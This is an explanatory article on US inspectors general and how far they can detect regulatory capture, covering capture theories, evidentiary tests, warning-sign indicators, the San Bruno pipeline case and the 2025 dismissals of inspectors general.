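# Inspectors general for regulators: how they work, and whether they can police regulatory capture in technology agencies

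## What an inspector general does, and what regulatory capture is

An inspector general (IG) is an official who audits and investigates a government body from within. The IG reports to the head of that body and to the legislature and recommends changes, but does not run the body's programmes and cannot order anyone to act. The office has its longest record in the United States, which had 70 statutory IGs in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Thirty-three are "establishment" IGs, whom the President appoints, with the Senate's consent, to departments and large agencies. Another 30 serve in smaller bodies called "designated federal entities" (DFEs), whose heads appoint them. The other seven work under separate laws, mostly in offices that serve Congress. Each IG runs an office of inspector general (OIG)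 with a staff and budget, and together these offices employ more than 14,000 people.

Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator's decisions away from its public purpose and towards the interests of those it regulates. Congress created inspectors general mainly to tackle fraud, waste and bad management rather than capture, and the design of the office still reflects that.

### The problem the office was meant to solve

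By 1950 the federal government had grown too big for Congress's audit arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), to audit alone, so Congress told agency heads to set up internal audit. Many did it badly, and some did not do it at all. Between 1966 and 1970 GAO reviewed internal audit in nine departments and nine major agencies. It found that in most of them the auditor answered to an official who also ran activities subject to audit, which meant the auditor might have to report failings in his own supervisor's work.

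*The Inspector General Act of 1978* (1988), a ten-year review of the law by the House Committee on Government Operations, described problems the committee had found in the 1960s and 1970s. Auditors and investigators needed their superiors' approval to open a case, units in the same agency did not coordinate, and some audit cycles lasted 20 years.

The best-known example comes from the Department of Agriculture. Billie Sol Estes, a Texas businessman, spent about ten years building a business in cotton allotments and farm storage at the department's expense before his arrest in 1962. Several of the department's audit and investigative units had looked at parts of the business, but nobody had combined their findings. Secretary Orville Freeman then merged the department's auditors and investigators into one office, under a senior official who reported directly to him. The Senate Committee on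 Governmental Affairs traced the inspector general "concept" to this merger in *Inspector General Act Amendments of 1987* (1987). GAO thought well of the new office, but it existed only because the Secretary wanted it, and a later Secretary, Earl Butz, abolished it in 1974.

Around the same time, a congressional investigation found that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had more than 110,000 employees, ten investigators in its central unit and a ten-year backlog of cases. In October 1976 Congress created an IG for the department by statute, so that no Secretary could abolish the office by memorandum. The Department of Energy got one in 1977, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 created 12 more.

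Congress gave the new offices three purposes, which still stand:

- to conduct and supervise audits and investigations of the agency's programmes and operations;
- to recommend policies that promote economy, efficiency and effectiveness, and that prevent and detect fraud and abuse;
- to keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems and about progress in correcting them.

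Capture is not on the list. An IG who wants to look for it has to come at it through effectiveness or through abuse.

Most independent regulators stayed outside the system for another decade. In 1984, GAO surveyed 99 bodies without statutory IGs and found that some had no audit coverage. In the Inspector General Act Amendments of 1988, Congress created the DFE category, which included the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It placed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with the larger establishments.

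The nuclear case is the most directly relevant to capture. The NRC had run its own Office of Inspector and Auditor since 1975, but the commissioners appointed its director, could dismiss him without telling Congress, and could abolish the office by majority vote. The Senate committee concluded that in 1985 people at the agency had deliberately withheld from this office evidence of possible wrongdoing by a commissioner or his staff. Commissioner James Asselstine testified that he had struggled to persuade employees to take concerns about senior managers to the office because they did not trust it.

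A second NRC unit, the Office of Investigations, investigated misconduct by the licensed companies. In 1985 the Justice Department complained of "opposition as well as resistance within the NRC" to exposing deliberate wrongdoing by licensees. From 1986 the regulatory staff had to find a "regulatory need" before sending the office a case. A new board screened these referrals, which fell sharply in the board's first five months.

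The Senate committee wanted both units under the new IG, but Congress transferred only the Office of Inspector and Auditor. This split is typical. An IG may follow an agency's money to contractors and grantees, but the agency itself ordinarily checks the firms it regulates, and the IG checks how well the agency does this.

### Reporting to the agency and to Congress

The 1978 Act places an IG under the "general supervision" of the agency head or the deputy, and nobody else in the agency. Neither may stop the IG from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. The IG sends the agency head a report twice a year, and the head must forward it to Congress within 30 days, with any comments. The IG reports "particularly serious or flagrant" problems immediately, and the head must forward those reports to Congress within seven days.

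An inspector general (IG) reports to both the agency head and Congress, who are often at odds. People in the field call this uncomfortable position "walking the barbed wire fence," according to *Searching for Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement* (Johnson and Newcomer, 2019). An agency must respond to an IG's recommendations but may reject them, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute anyone an IG suspects of a crime. The IG therefore has to persuade, and an agency head has more reason to listen when Congress is also reading the IG's reports.

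The ban on blocking an audit has exceptions, but a Senate committee refused to add one for policymaking. In the 1980s the Treasury asked Congress to let its future IG review only the "execution" of policy, not its "formulation". The committee saw no clear line between the two and feared that the Treasury could use such a rule to shield all its work from review. It also wanted an IG to be free to investigate, for instance, an assistant secretary whose financial conflict of interest had influenced their decisions.

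Yet Congress lets the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve Board halt an audit that needs access to policy deliberations whose disclosure could move markets. Whoever halts an audit must give the IG written reasons, and the IG must send them to Congress within 30 days. That requirement is a real safeguard, but the exception covers the records most likely to show an industry's influence on a financial regulator.

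### Audits, evaluations and investigations

IGs do three main kinds of work. An audit examines a programme, often across many offices, under GAO's standards for government auditing. An evaluation, which many IGs call an inspection, usually covers one aspect of a programme or a single site. It follows standards from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates and oversees IGs, and requires less evidence and documentation than an audit. An investigation examines the conduct of a person or a contractor, and can lead directly to prosecution, dismissal or a ban on government contracts.

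The Congressional Research Service illustrates the difference between audits, inspections and investigations with the IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs, who used all three on the same complaint, long waits for medical care. The audit covered waiting times and access to care at several medical centres in one regional network. The inspection covered access and quality of care in the department's Alaska health system. The investigation examined allegations that employees in Salisbury, North Carolina, had manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling goals.

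The choice of tool limits what an IG can find. An investigation may catch a bank examiner who did a favour for a future employer. If a whole enforcement programme has gone soft and nobody has broken a rule, there is no suspect, and only an audit or an evaluation is likely to detect the problem. IGs tend to focus on other work, however. In *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) note that IGs are usually judged by arrests, indictments, savings and money recovered. Finding soft enforcement adds little to any of these measures.

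### Offices that resemble an inspector general

GAO is the body most similar to an IG. It works only for Congress, from outside the agencies and under its own statutes, and it can follow a subject across departments. An IG is normally limited to his or her own agency, but works there every day and knows it better. Britain has no general system of American-style IGs. Its departments rely on internal audit, and the National Audit Office examines their spending for Parliament.

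An internal audit unit serves management, which decides what the unit examines and who reads the results. When the Senate committee moved the Treasury's auditors under an IG, it let bureau chiefs employ their own staff to spot problems in daily operations, but did not expect those staff to be as independent as an IG.

An ombudsman starts from an individual's complaint that a public body treated them unfairly, and looks mainly for a remedy in that case. Ethics offices work before anyone complains, advising officials on conflict-of-interest rules and reviewing their financial disclosures. In US agencies, they generally refer suspected breaches to the IG. An ethics office can tell an official to withdraw from a matter, but the IG investigates what the official did before withdrawing.

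### Regulatory capture

In *Protecting the Public Interest*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Bagley (2010) defined a captured agency as one that "caters to narrow, private interests at the expense of the public welfare". Scholars have offered several accounts of how agencies become captured, and an investigator would look in different places depending on the account.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), described regulatory capture as ageing. A legislature creates a commission when public anger at an industry is high, and the young commission is zealous but inexperienced. The public then loses interest while the companies stay engaged. The commission deals with them constantly, settles into routine and ends up protecting the industry it was set up to restrain. This can happen without anyone being corrupt. Samuel Huntington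 had made a similar charge in 1952 against the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, which he thought had come to treat the public interest and the railways' interest as the same. Bernstein's account makes decline look inevitable, but some agencies recover.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit from the start. Only the state can coerce, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidy. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

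Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action to explain why voters put up with this, according to an essay in ProMarket (2021). A few producers with a lot at stake will organise, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not. Bagley gives the example of a coal-fired power station, whose owner will find lobbying worthwhile. Someone who would like cleaner air gains only slightly from a campaign, and gains just as much without joining it.

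Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer and the railways therefore faced less competition from trucks, and where a larger share of highways had a good surface. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

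This is weaker support than the article's reputation suggests. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, so road quality reflects a public interest, and the results fit a rule shaped by both lobbying and sensible road management. The limits in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain by the public interest. Both states capped the load at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

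Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He also allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

The strong version of capture theory became harder to defend in the 1970s and 1980s, when Congress dismantled much of the price and entry regulation that Stigler had in view and passed laws on clean air, clean water and workplace safety that industry had plainly not sought. Later accounts, which Bagley summarises, therefore try to explain how firms soften or narrow rules they never wanted. Much of firms' influence comes from the regulator's dependence on information that only they have and that they can slant. The regulator may also want to avoid a lawsuit or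 a political fight with a powerful industry, and firms can afford to comment on every draft rule and contest every decision.

A regulator can also depend financially on the companies it oversees. Two federal banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the former Office of Thrift Supervision, were funded by fees from banks that could switch to another regulator's charter if they disliked the rules.

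A shared outlook is harder to detect. Officials who came from an industry, hope to return to it, or talk to its people all day may come to see problems the way people in the industry do. A search for bribes or broken rules would miss this, because the officials can be acting in good faith.

On any of these accounts, capture comes in degrees. An agency may be captured on one issue and regulate vigorously on the next. A rule that benefits the public can also favour the firms already in the market. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about American drug regulation: proving that a new medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and large established companies bear that cost more easily than small innovators. Few people would say that the requirement is a product of capture.

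Bagley thinks most agencies resist pressure well and that capture, where it occurs, does not always last. He also suspects that people who allege it often just dislike what an agency has done. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency was largely following the known views of President Reagan, who had won an election, though many observers thought it was putting industry first. Such cases make capture hard to prove, and they make it more useful to ask how far an agency is captured, and on which decisions, than whether it is captured.

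Agencies that deal with advanced AI have reason to consider regulatory capture early, because a few developers hold most of the models and much of the expertise. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests such models for dangerous capabilities and studies how to make them safer. The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

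## What would show that a regulator has been captured

*Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) lists three things that anyone who suspects an industry has bent a regulator's decisions must establish: what the industry did to influence the agency, what the agency did, and whether the agency would have done its job more zealously without the pressure. Records and interviews can often establish the first two. The third depends on what would have happened otherwise, and Bagley told the Senate that most of the time nobody can know that.

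### Contacts and decisions

An investigator needs a chronological record of all meetings, phone calls and emails between an agency and the companies it regulates, even though most are innocuous, to see who spoke to whom before a decision. Bagley would add messages between the agency and individual members of Congress, donations from regulated companies to members of the subcommittee that oversees the agency, and any sign that officials traded favours for future jobs.

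An IG can get most of the evidence the agency holds. If a congressman writes to the agency about a pending case, the letter will be in its files. But the files won't include what a lobbyist told the congressman beforehand, and an IG has little scope to find out.

The investigator then examines the agency's decisions and checks whether it left its enforcement powers unused, weakened a draft rule after companies objected, or chose not to regulate at all. Successive drafts show when a text changed, and case files show which kinds of case the agency drops. Career staff can say whether political appointees kept siding with the industry. In 2008, for example, the staff of a House committee reported that the Food and Drug Administration had ignored warnings from its own scientists and career officials about a policy generous to drug companies. That is good evidence that managers overruled their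 experts, but it doesn't show why they did.

These two jobs need different people, because tracing contacts is much like investigating a fraud, while judging whether a decision was poor takes lawyers and enforcement specialists who know the field. Bagley credited IGs with independence, almost unlimited access and inside knowledge, but he proposed a separate office to judge decisions because he thought IGs were unlikely to take on that harder inquiry.

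### Would the agency have acted differently?

Investigators can observe lobbying but not its influence, the law professor Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. To judge that influence, they have to estimate what the regulator would have done if nobody had lobbied it. Even if the lobbying changed the outcome, the result may be hard to call capture. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to cut the cost of a new standard from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The industry saves money by lobbying, but it still pays billions more than it would without the regulation. If the original standard would have cost far more than it was worth, the lobbying may not have harmed the public.

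Occasionally an official's confession answers the third question. A former Air Force procurement official, jailed for conspiring to favour Boeing, admitted that the company would have lost some military projects, or received less for them, if she had not been seeking jobs for herself, her daughter and her son-in-law.

If no official confesses, the next best evidence of capture is a staff recommendation made before the company applied pressure. For example, inspectors might propose a fine, which the agency then drops after the company calls a senior official, without any new facts in the file. The inspectors' proposal shows what the agency was planning to do before the call. An investigator can also compare how the agency treated the company with how it treated similar companies that did not lobby.

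Neither comparison is conclusive, because the companies that lobby hardest may have the best case, and the inspectors may have made a mistake. Inspectors who expect their managers to overrule them may also stop proposing fines, so that even the first draft reflects the pressure.

The same uncertainty hurts an innocent agency. Once someone has accused it of capture, critics can blame capture for almost any concession it makes to industry, and Bagley points out that the agency will struggle to prove its good faith.

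### The pipeline agency and its rival explanations

Bagley used the natural-gas pipeline explosion of 9 September 2010 in a residential area of San Bruno, California, to show how much an investigator would have to rule out before concluding that a regulator had been captured. GAO and the Congressional Research Service had been raising concerns for a decade about the federal regulator, the Department of Transportation's Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. Pipeline accidents had killed 60 people and injured 230 in five years. The energy industry was well organised, and hardly anyone else had heard of the agency. All this is consistent with capture, but Bagley did not think capture was the only explanation, or even the most likely one.

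The agency may have lacked the legal power to pursue violators. If so, its files should contain lawyers' advice that it could not act, and requests to Congress for more authority. A change in the law offers another test. In 2016 Congress let the agency issue emergency orders about urgent industry-wide dangers without prior notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOT's Federal Pipeline Safety Program* (2016). If an agency uses new powers promptly, the old law probably was an obstacle, but if it doesn't use them when a clear danger arises, a lack of legal power is a weak explanation for its earlier inaction.

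The agency may also have had too few staff. Its budget more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, to about $164 million (before adjusting for inflation), and much of the money was for inspectors. But the Congressional Research Service found that competition from private employers made it hard to recruit and keep them. An investigator would compare funded posts, filled posts and completed inspections in each region. If a shortage explains the leniency, offices with the most empty posts should be the most lenient, and sensible managers would send the remaining inspectors to the most dangerous pipelines. If fully staffed offices are just as lenient, or managers move inspectors away from the companies that complain most, the shortage explains little.

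Bagley noticed a problem with both explanations. Congress decides the agency's powers and budget, and the industry lobbies Congress. The pipeline programme's authorisation expired in September 2023, though Congress kept funding it. In July 2026, as Portuondo reported in *Pipeline safety talks face new hurdle as Fitzpatrick draws red line* (2026), one House Republican was threatening to oppose the long-delayed renewal unless it included multimillion-dollar penalties for operators that fail to report or deal with leaks. Decisions like these can leave an honest agency weak, and an IG who examines only the agency will not learn who influenced those decisions.

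Incompetence is hard to tell from capture because careless inspectors mostly miss violations, so their errors favour the industry, as those of captured officials do. Work in which the industry has no stake, such as the agency's record-keeping or its handling of grants, is more useful evidence. Incompetence becomes more plausible if that work is equally bad, and much less plausible if staff found the violations and their superiors dropped them.

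The federal agency concentrates on pipelines that cross state lines and leaves most inspection of the others to the states, so it could resist capture itself and still fail because a state regulator had been captured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, recorded in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) that the San Bruno line was intrastate. The California Public Utilities Commission had failed to detect weaknesses in Pacific Gas and Electric's safety programme.

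The NTSB also blamed both the state commission and the Department of Transportation for exempting existing pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have revealed the defects. To divide responsibility between the state and federal agencies, an investigator would need to know what federal officials had learned about California's inspections and what they did about it.

Finally, the agency may have made a defensible judgment about cost. Testing old pipelines is expensive, and preventing every explosion would cost more than the public would pay. If the agency made such a judgment, there should be an analysis from before the decision, with figures that the agency checked and did not simply take from pipeline companies. An analysis written after the accident is much weaker evidence. It also counts against the agency if it relaxes rules on grounds of cost only when companies object. Ten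 years after the San Bruno explosion, Hall (2020) testified for the NTSB to the California Senate that requirements the agency had proposed would not have helped to mitigate that explosion. This suggests a persistent gap in the rules, but it does not show whether cost, caution or lobbying caused it.

A sixth explanation, political direction, has become more important since Bagley wrote. Oil & Gas Watch's *As nearly 4,000 miles of new gas pipelines roll across Texas* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration was cutting enforcement of pipeline safety rules during the biggest boom in gas pipeline construction in two decades. If the agency is following the president's views, as the Environmental Protection Agency did under Reagan, an investigator would expect to find instructions from political appointees, a drop in enforcement after they arrived, and similar leniency towards every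 operator. Leniency towards only the companies with good access would look more like capture.

Research on mine safety shows why political direction should be distinguished from capture. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on preventing capture, Moss and Carpenter report that Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found political appointees had a measurable effect on the mine regulator's actions beyond the industry's influence. But industries also lobby presidents, so a finding of political direction does not rule out capture higher up in government.

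### A stricter test

Bagley's three questions assume that the investigator already knows what the agency ought to have done. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require the investigator to spell it out. Their test asks for:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence or argument to show it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
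- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the statutes Congress has passed could be used to define the public interest. This suits an IG, who can compare an agency's conduct with its statutes without judging how much regulation is desirable. It works less well where Congress has given an agency conflicting goals, such as promoting drilling and protecting the environment, because the law may then permit the agency to favour drilling.

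The second requirement rules out the common inference that whoever gains from a rule must have captured the regulator. Every regulation leaves somebody better off, so this reasoning would find capture almost everywhere. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms that had complied with a federal limit on cotton dust no longer pressed for changes to it, presumably because the cost of compliance kept out newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might equally have survived through inertia, because American law is hard to change, or because the public liked it.

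The third requirement rules out arguments from motive. Writers on capture have long quoted an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come to take the "railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss note that the letter contains a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome. It is not evidence that the prediction came true.

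Few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Stigler cited, probably comes closest, but even there they find the industry's part hard to prove. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined another supposedly classic case, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting. Later writers had assumed that existing stations arranged the refusal to keep out competitors, but Moss and Decker found no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Broadcasters had no need to, since listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision.

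Carpenter and Moss's test requires less proof of causation than Bagley's. The industry's efforts need only have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the policy shift, whereas Bagley asks whether the agency would have acted differently without them. Carpenter and Moss's test is strict because it requires evidence of the industry's intent, which is mostly in the companies' files, not the agency's. They accept that it may miss real cases of capture, but they consider false alarms the more common error.

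Scholars can reasonably require proof of the industry's intent, but an IG who waited for it would report very little. An IG does not need that proof. If an agency has drifted from its statute, an IG can report the drift as a failure of effectiveness, describe the industry contacts that came before it and recommend a remedy without using the word "capture".

Even if capture were proved, the rules would usually still be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter compare a regulation's benefits (B) with its costs (K) and the loss that capture causes (C). They call capture "weak" as long as B − K − C stays above the minimum that justifies having the regulation, and "strong" once it falls below. If the benefits are 100, the costs are 60 and any positive balance is enough, capture can cause a loss of almost 40 before the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or starting again. They suspect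 that strong capture is rare.

### When nobody has done anything wrong

The law professor James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" when regulators come to share an industry's outlook. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter of the same book, he describes three ways it happens: regulators trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of high status, and avoid upsetting people they know and will meet again.

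Each route has experimental support. Officers in training in the Swiss army were more trusting towards members of their own platoon, even though the groupings were random. Players in a bargaining game offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the label was effectively random. Supermarket cashiers worked differently depending on how productive the colleagues behind them were, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues.

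Kwak thinks these pressures helped American banks in the years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Bankers were rich and admired, many regulators had worked in banking or might do so later, and the questions were so technical that officials relied on people they trusted. He describes a bank executive who introduced himself in 2010 to a man he took for a member of the new consumer protection bureau's team. The man, who actually worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

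That anecdote is telling, but it is far from proof. Researchers can assign status at random in a laboratory and measure the effect, but they cannot do this with bank examiners. Officials can also give respectable reasons for their decisions. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed to exempt national banks from more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of its proposal. Supporters of such exemptions could argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak accepts that many of the period's policies were open to plausible disagreement, and that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that culture decided the outcome. He wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part was distinguishing cultural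 capture from "plain old ideology".

Carpenter and Moss count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harmed the public and companies deliberately brought it about for their own gain. A planned industry campaign to befriend and flatter regulators could meet this test, and an investigator who found the plan would have solid evidence. If regulators simply admired bankers, the case would fail the test, however bad the results were.

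Internal emails sometimes show that a regulator's staff have come to share the industry's outlook. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) discusses messages from inside the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about its case against Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer who wanted to pursue senior executives, had warned colleagues against adopting "the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". The head of the team that investigated such products wrote an email about charging decisions, and Kwak reads it as sympathy for defendants in general, as good people who had done one bad thing. He calls the email a smoking gun but says he cannot judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. If it would have lost, the sympathy may have made no difference.

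An investigator could sometimes prove that a regulator's staff sympathized with the industry, but very rarely that this sympathy changed a decision. Treating cultural capture as a risk is more practical. An IG can check how many of the staff share a background with people in the industry, whom they meet, and whether anyone independent tests the industry's technical claims. These checks don't require accusing anyone, and if they find weaknesses, the IG can justifiably recommend changes even if every decision so far has been sound.

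### Reading the signs

There is no accepted list of warning signs of capture. Carpenter complained in ProMarket in 2016 that society had never agreed on how to measure capture or which "red flags" to look for. He thought inspectors general had the right tools to trace industry influence but worried that they were too busy.

Each of the usual signs of capture also has an innocent explanation. In early 2011 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission was writing new rules for derivatives. Its chairman estimated that large institutions and corporations probably accounted for more than 90 per cent of some 475 recent meetings, according to Kwak. The imbalance is striking, but the agency needed to know how the market worked, and investor groups had far fewer people to send. *Regulatory capture and quality*, a formal model of lobbying, implies that shielding officials completely from capture is not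 always best, because the chance of swaying them can encourage an industry to produce useful information.

The signs are more persuasive when several of them concern the same decision. A waiver alone means little, but it needs explaining if specialists opposed it and a manager granted it the day after meeting the company, with no new analysis in the file. It also helps to draw a sample of decisions before knowing how they turned out. Regulators routinely meet with the companies they oversee, so an investigator who works backwards from a disaster will find meetings whether or not they influenced the decision.

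| Indicator | What it can show | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting logs | Companies had much more access than others, or met officials just before a decision | Officials needed technical information, and other groups had nobody to send | Whether officials sought other views and tested what the companies told them |
| Messages from legislators | A legislator pressed the agency on behalf of a company | Legislators routinely take up constituents' problems | Whether the agency changed course, and on what stated grounds |
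| Job talks | An official was seeking work with a company while handling its case | The official withdrew from the case, or had no say in it | Dates of the talks, recusal records and the official's part in the decision |
| Edits to drafts | A requirement disappeared, or a company's wording appeared, after the company objected | The company had spotted an error or an unworkable requirement | Whether the file gives a reason, and what staff thought at the time |
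| Overruled staff | Managers repeatedly rejected expert advice in a company's favour | Managers weighed law, cost or policy that the experts had not considered | Whether managers also overrule staff against companies, and record why |
| Enforcement rates | The agency penalises less often, or spares certain companies | Compliance improved, posts were empty, elected leaders changed the policy, or staff preferred easy cases | Penalties per violation found, accident data and the treatment of similar companies |
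| Waivers | The agency excuses companies so often that the rule has little effect | The rule suits some equipment badly, and the companies offered equal protection | Whether the agency ever refuses, sets conditions and checks them |

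## Appointing, funding and protecting the watchdog

An IG who follows up signs like these may have to criticise the people who appoint IGs, set their budgets and can dismiss them. Congress has written rules to protect IGs in all three areas, but much of their security came from custom. New Presidents generally kept their predecessors' IGs, a tradition that *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025) describes as founded "in presidential respect rather than in law". Soskin was the Transportation Department's IG until January 2025, when President Trump dismissed him and most other presidentially appointed IGs.

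### Who appoints an IG

The President appoints 35 of the 70 statutory IGs, according to the Congressional Research Service's August 2026 count. These are the 33 establishment IGs and two in intelligence. Agency heads appoint the other 35, which are the 30 DFE IGs and five in offices that serve Congress. Whoever appoints an IG must choose "without regard to political affiliation" and on the basis of integrity and ability in a field such as auditing, law or investigation. CIGIE, the IGs' own council, suggests candidates, but the President and agency heads don't have to choose them.

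The usual argument for presidential appointment is that it makes an IG more independent. GAO's general counsel told Congress in 2009 that an IG is more independent the further the appointing official is from the body under audit. Another argument is that it gives the IG higher rank. Soskin thinks an IG can say "no" to a Cabinet secretary because the two are nearly equal in rank. But Senate confirmation can leave posts empty for long periods, and a President can choose an ally. In 2025 the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as IG for Veterans Affairs, although she had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she would audit.

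An agency head can fill the post faster and with less partisan argument, but chooses their own examiner. If a commission has been captured by the industry it regulates, its commissioners pick the person who ought to report it. They could avoid scrutiny without appointing a crony, by choosing a competent auditor who has no interest in enforcement policy.

Several of the most important financial and technology regulators choose their own IG:

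| Field | The agency chooses its IG | The President chooses, with Senate consent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Securities and Exchange Commission; Federal Reserve Board (whose IG also covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau); Commodity Futures Trading Commission; National Credit Union Administration; Farm Credit Administration | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation; Federal Housing Finance Agency; Treasury (which includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) |
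| Technology and communications | Federal Trade Commission | Federal Communications Commission; Commerce Department (which includes CAISI) |
| Safety | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Transportation Department |

The split reflects history more than risk. Congress put most smaller bodies in the DFE group in 1988. It has since moved a few to presidential appointment, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 1993 and the Federal Communications Commission in 2018, and has moved none the other way.

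### Who may remove an IG, and how

The President can dismiss an establishment IG for any reason. The head of a smaller body can also dismiss its DFE IG for any reason, but where a board or commission runs the body, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing. That means four members of a full five-member commission, or two if only three are in post.

The Postal Service's IG has the strongest protection against removal. The IG can be removed only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and only if seven of the Postal Service's nine governors and three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission agree. The objection to for-cause rules is that they can also keep a poor IG in office, because weak performance is hard to prove.

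For other IGs, Congress has relied on publicity. Since 2008 the President or agency head has had to notify Congress before removing one. After Trump dismissed two IGs in 2020, citing a loss of confidence, and refused to give lawmakers fuller reasons, Congress passed a stricter law in 2022 (The Washington Times, 2025). The notice must now reach Congress 30 days before the removal, give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", and disclose any inquiry into the IG. President Biden removed the Railroad Retirement Board's IG under the new rules in 2024.

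Requiring the President to explain a dismissal to Congress a month in advance is meant to deter bad dismissals and give Congress time to object. But Congress cannot veto the removal, and the law sets no penalty for ignoring the requirement.

On 24 January 2025, days into his second term, Trump dismissed IGs without giving Congress the notice and reasons required by law. They received two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

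Sources differ on how many IGs lost their jobs. The Congressional Research Service counts 18, Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* counts 17, and early press reports gave "at least 15". The missing notices probably explain much of the difference, because without them there was no official list. *Oversight diminished* (2026), from the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, counts 11 of 13 because it covers only Cabinet departments.

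Eight of the dismissed IGs sued, including those for Defense, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that the President had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. They had to show irreparable harm, and Reyes held that losing 30 days in office was not enough, because the President could send Congress a proper notice and lawfully remove them a month after they returned.

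Her reasoning is hard to fault on the law as written, but it leaves the 30-day rule with very little force, because a President who breaks it risks, at most, an order for back pay. Reyes put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the President's power to dismiss officials. The IGs' case then resumed, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare in August for motions for summary judgment, which would settle it without a trial. As of 22 July, the IGs had won no remedy.

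Congress could close the gap by declaring that a removal without notice has no effect, so that the IG keeps the office, pay and building access until 30 days after a valid notice. Courts would then have a definite rule to enforce. The change would also invite a stronger constitutional challenge, because the President would have to keep working with someone he had already tried to dismiss.

### Who acts during a vacancy

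When an establishment IG leaves, the official the IG has named as "first assistant" automatically becomes acting IG. The President may instead choose someone who has worked in an OIG for at least 90 of the previous 365 days, after giving Congress 30 days' written notice. Automatic succession keeps experienced staff in charge and keeps outsiders from influencing the choice. The President's power to choose someone else helps if the first assistant is weak, but a President can also use it to replace an acting IG who causes trouble.

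GAO found that IGs disagreed about whether acting IGs are less independent than permanent ones. Some said that acting IGs have the same legal powers and are usually career staff who value independence. Critics answer that an acting IG who wants the permanent job has a reason not to upset whoever makes the appointment.

A case at the Education Department shows how easily a president can replace an acting IG. René Rocque, the department's acting IG, told Congress that officials were stonewalling her office's investigation into the effects of staff cuts. Trump later replaced the acting heads of three IG offices, including hers. According to Government Executive, he can do this as long as the replacement works for an IG. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, but the law didn't require him to show any fault on her part.

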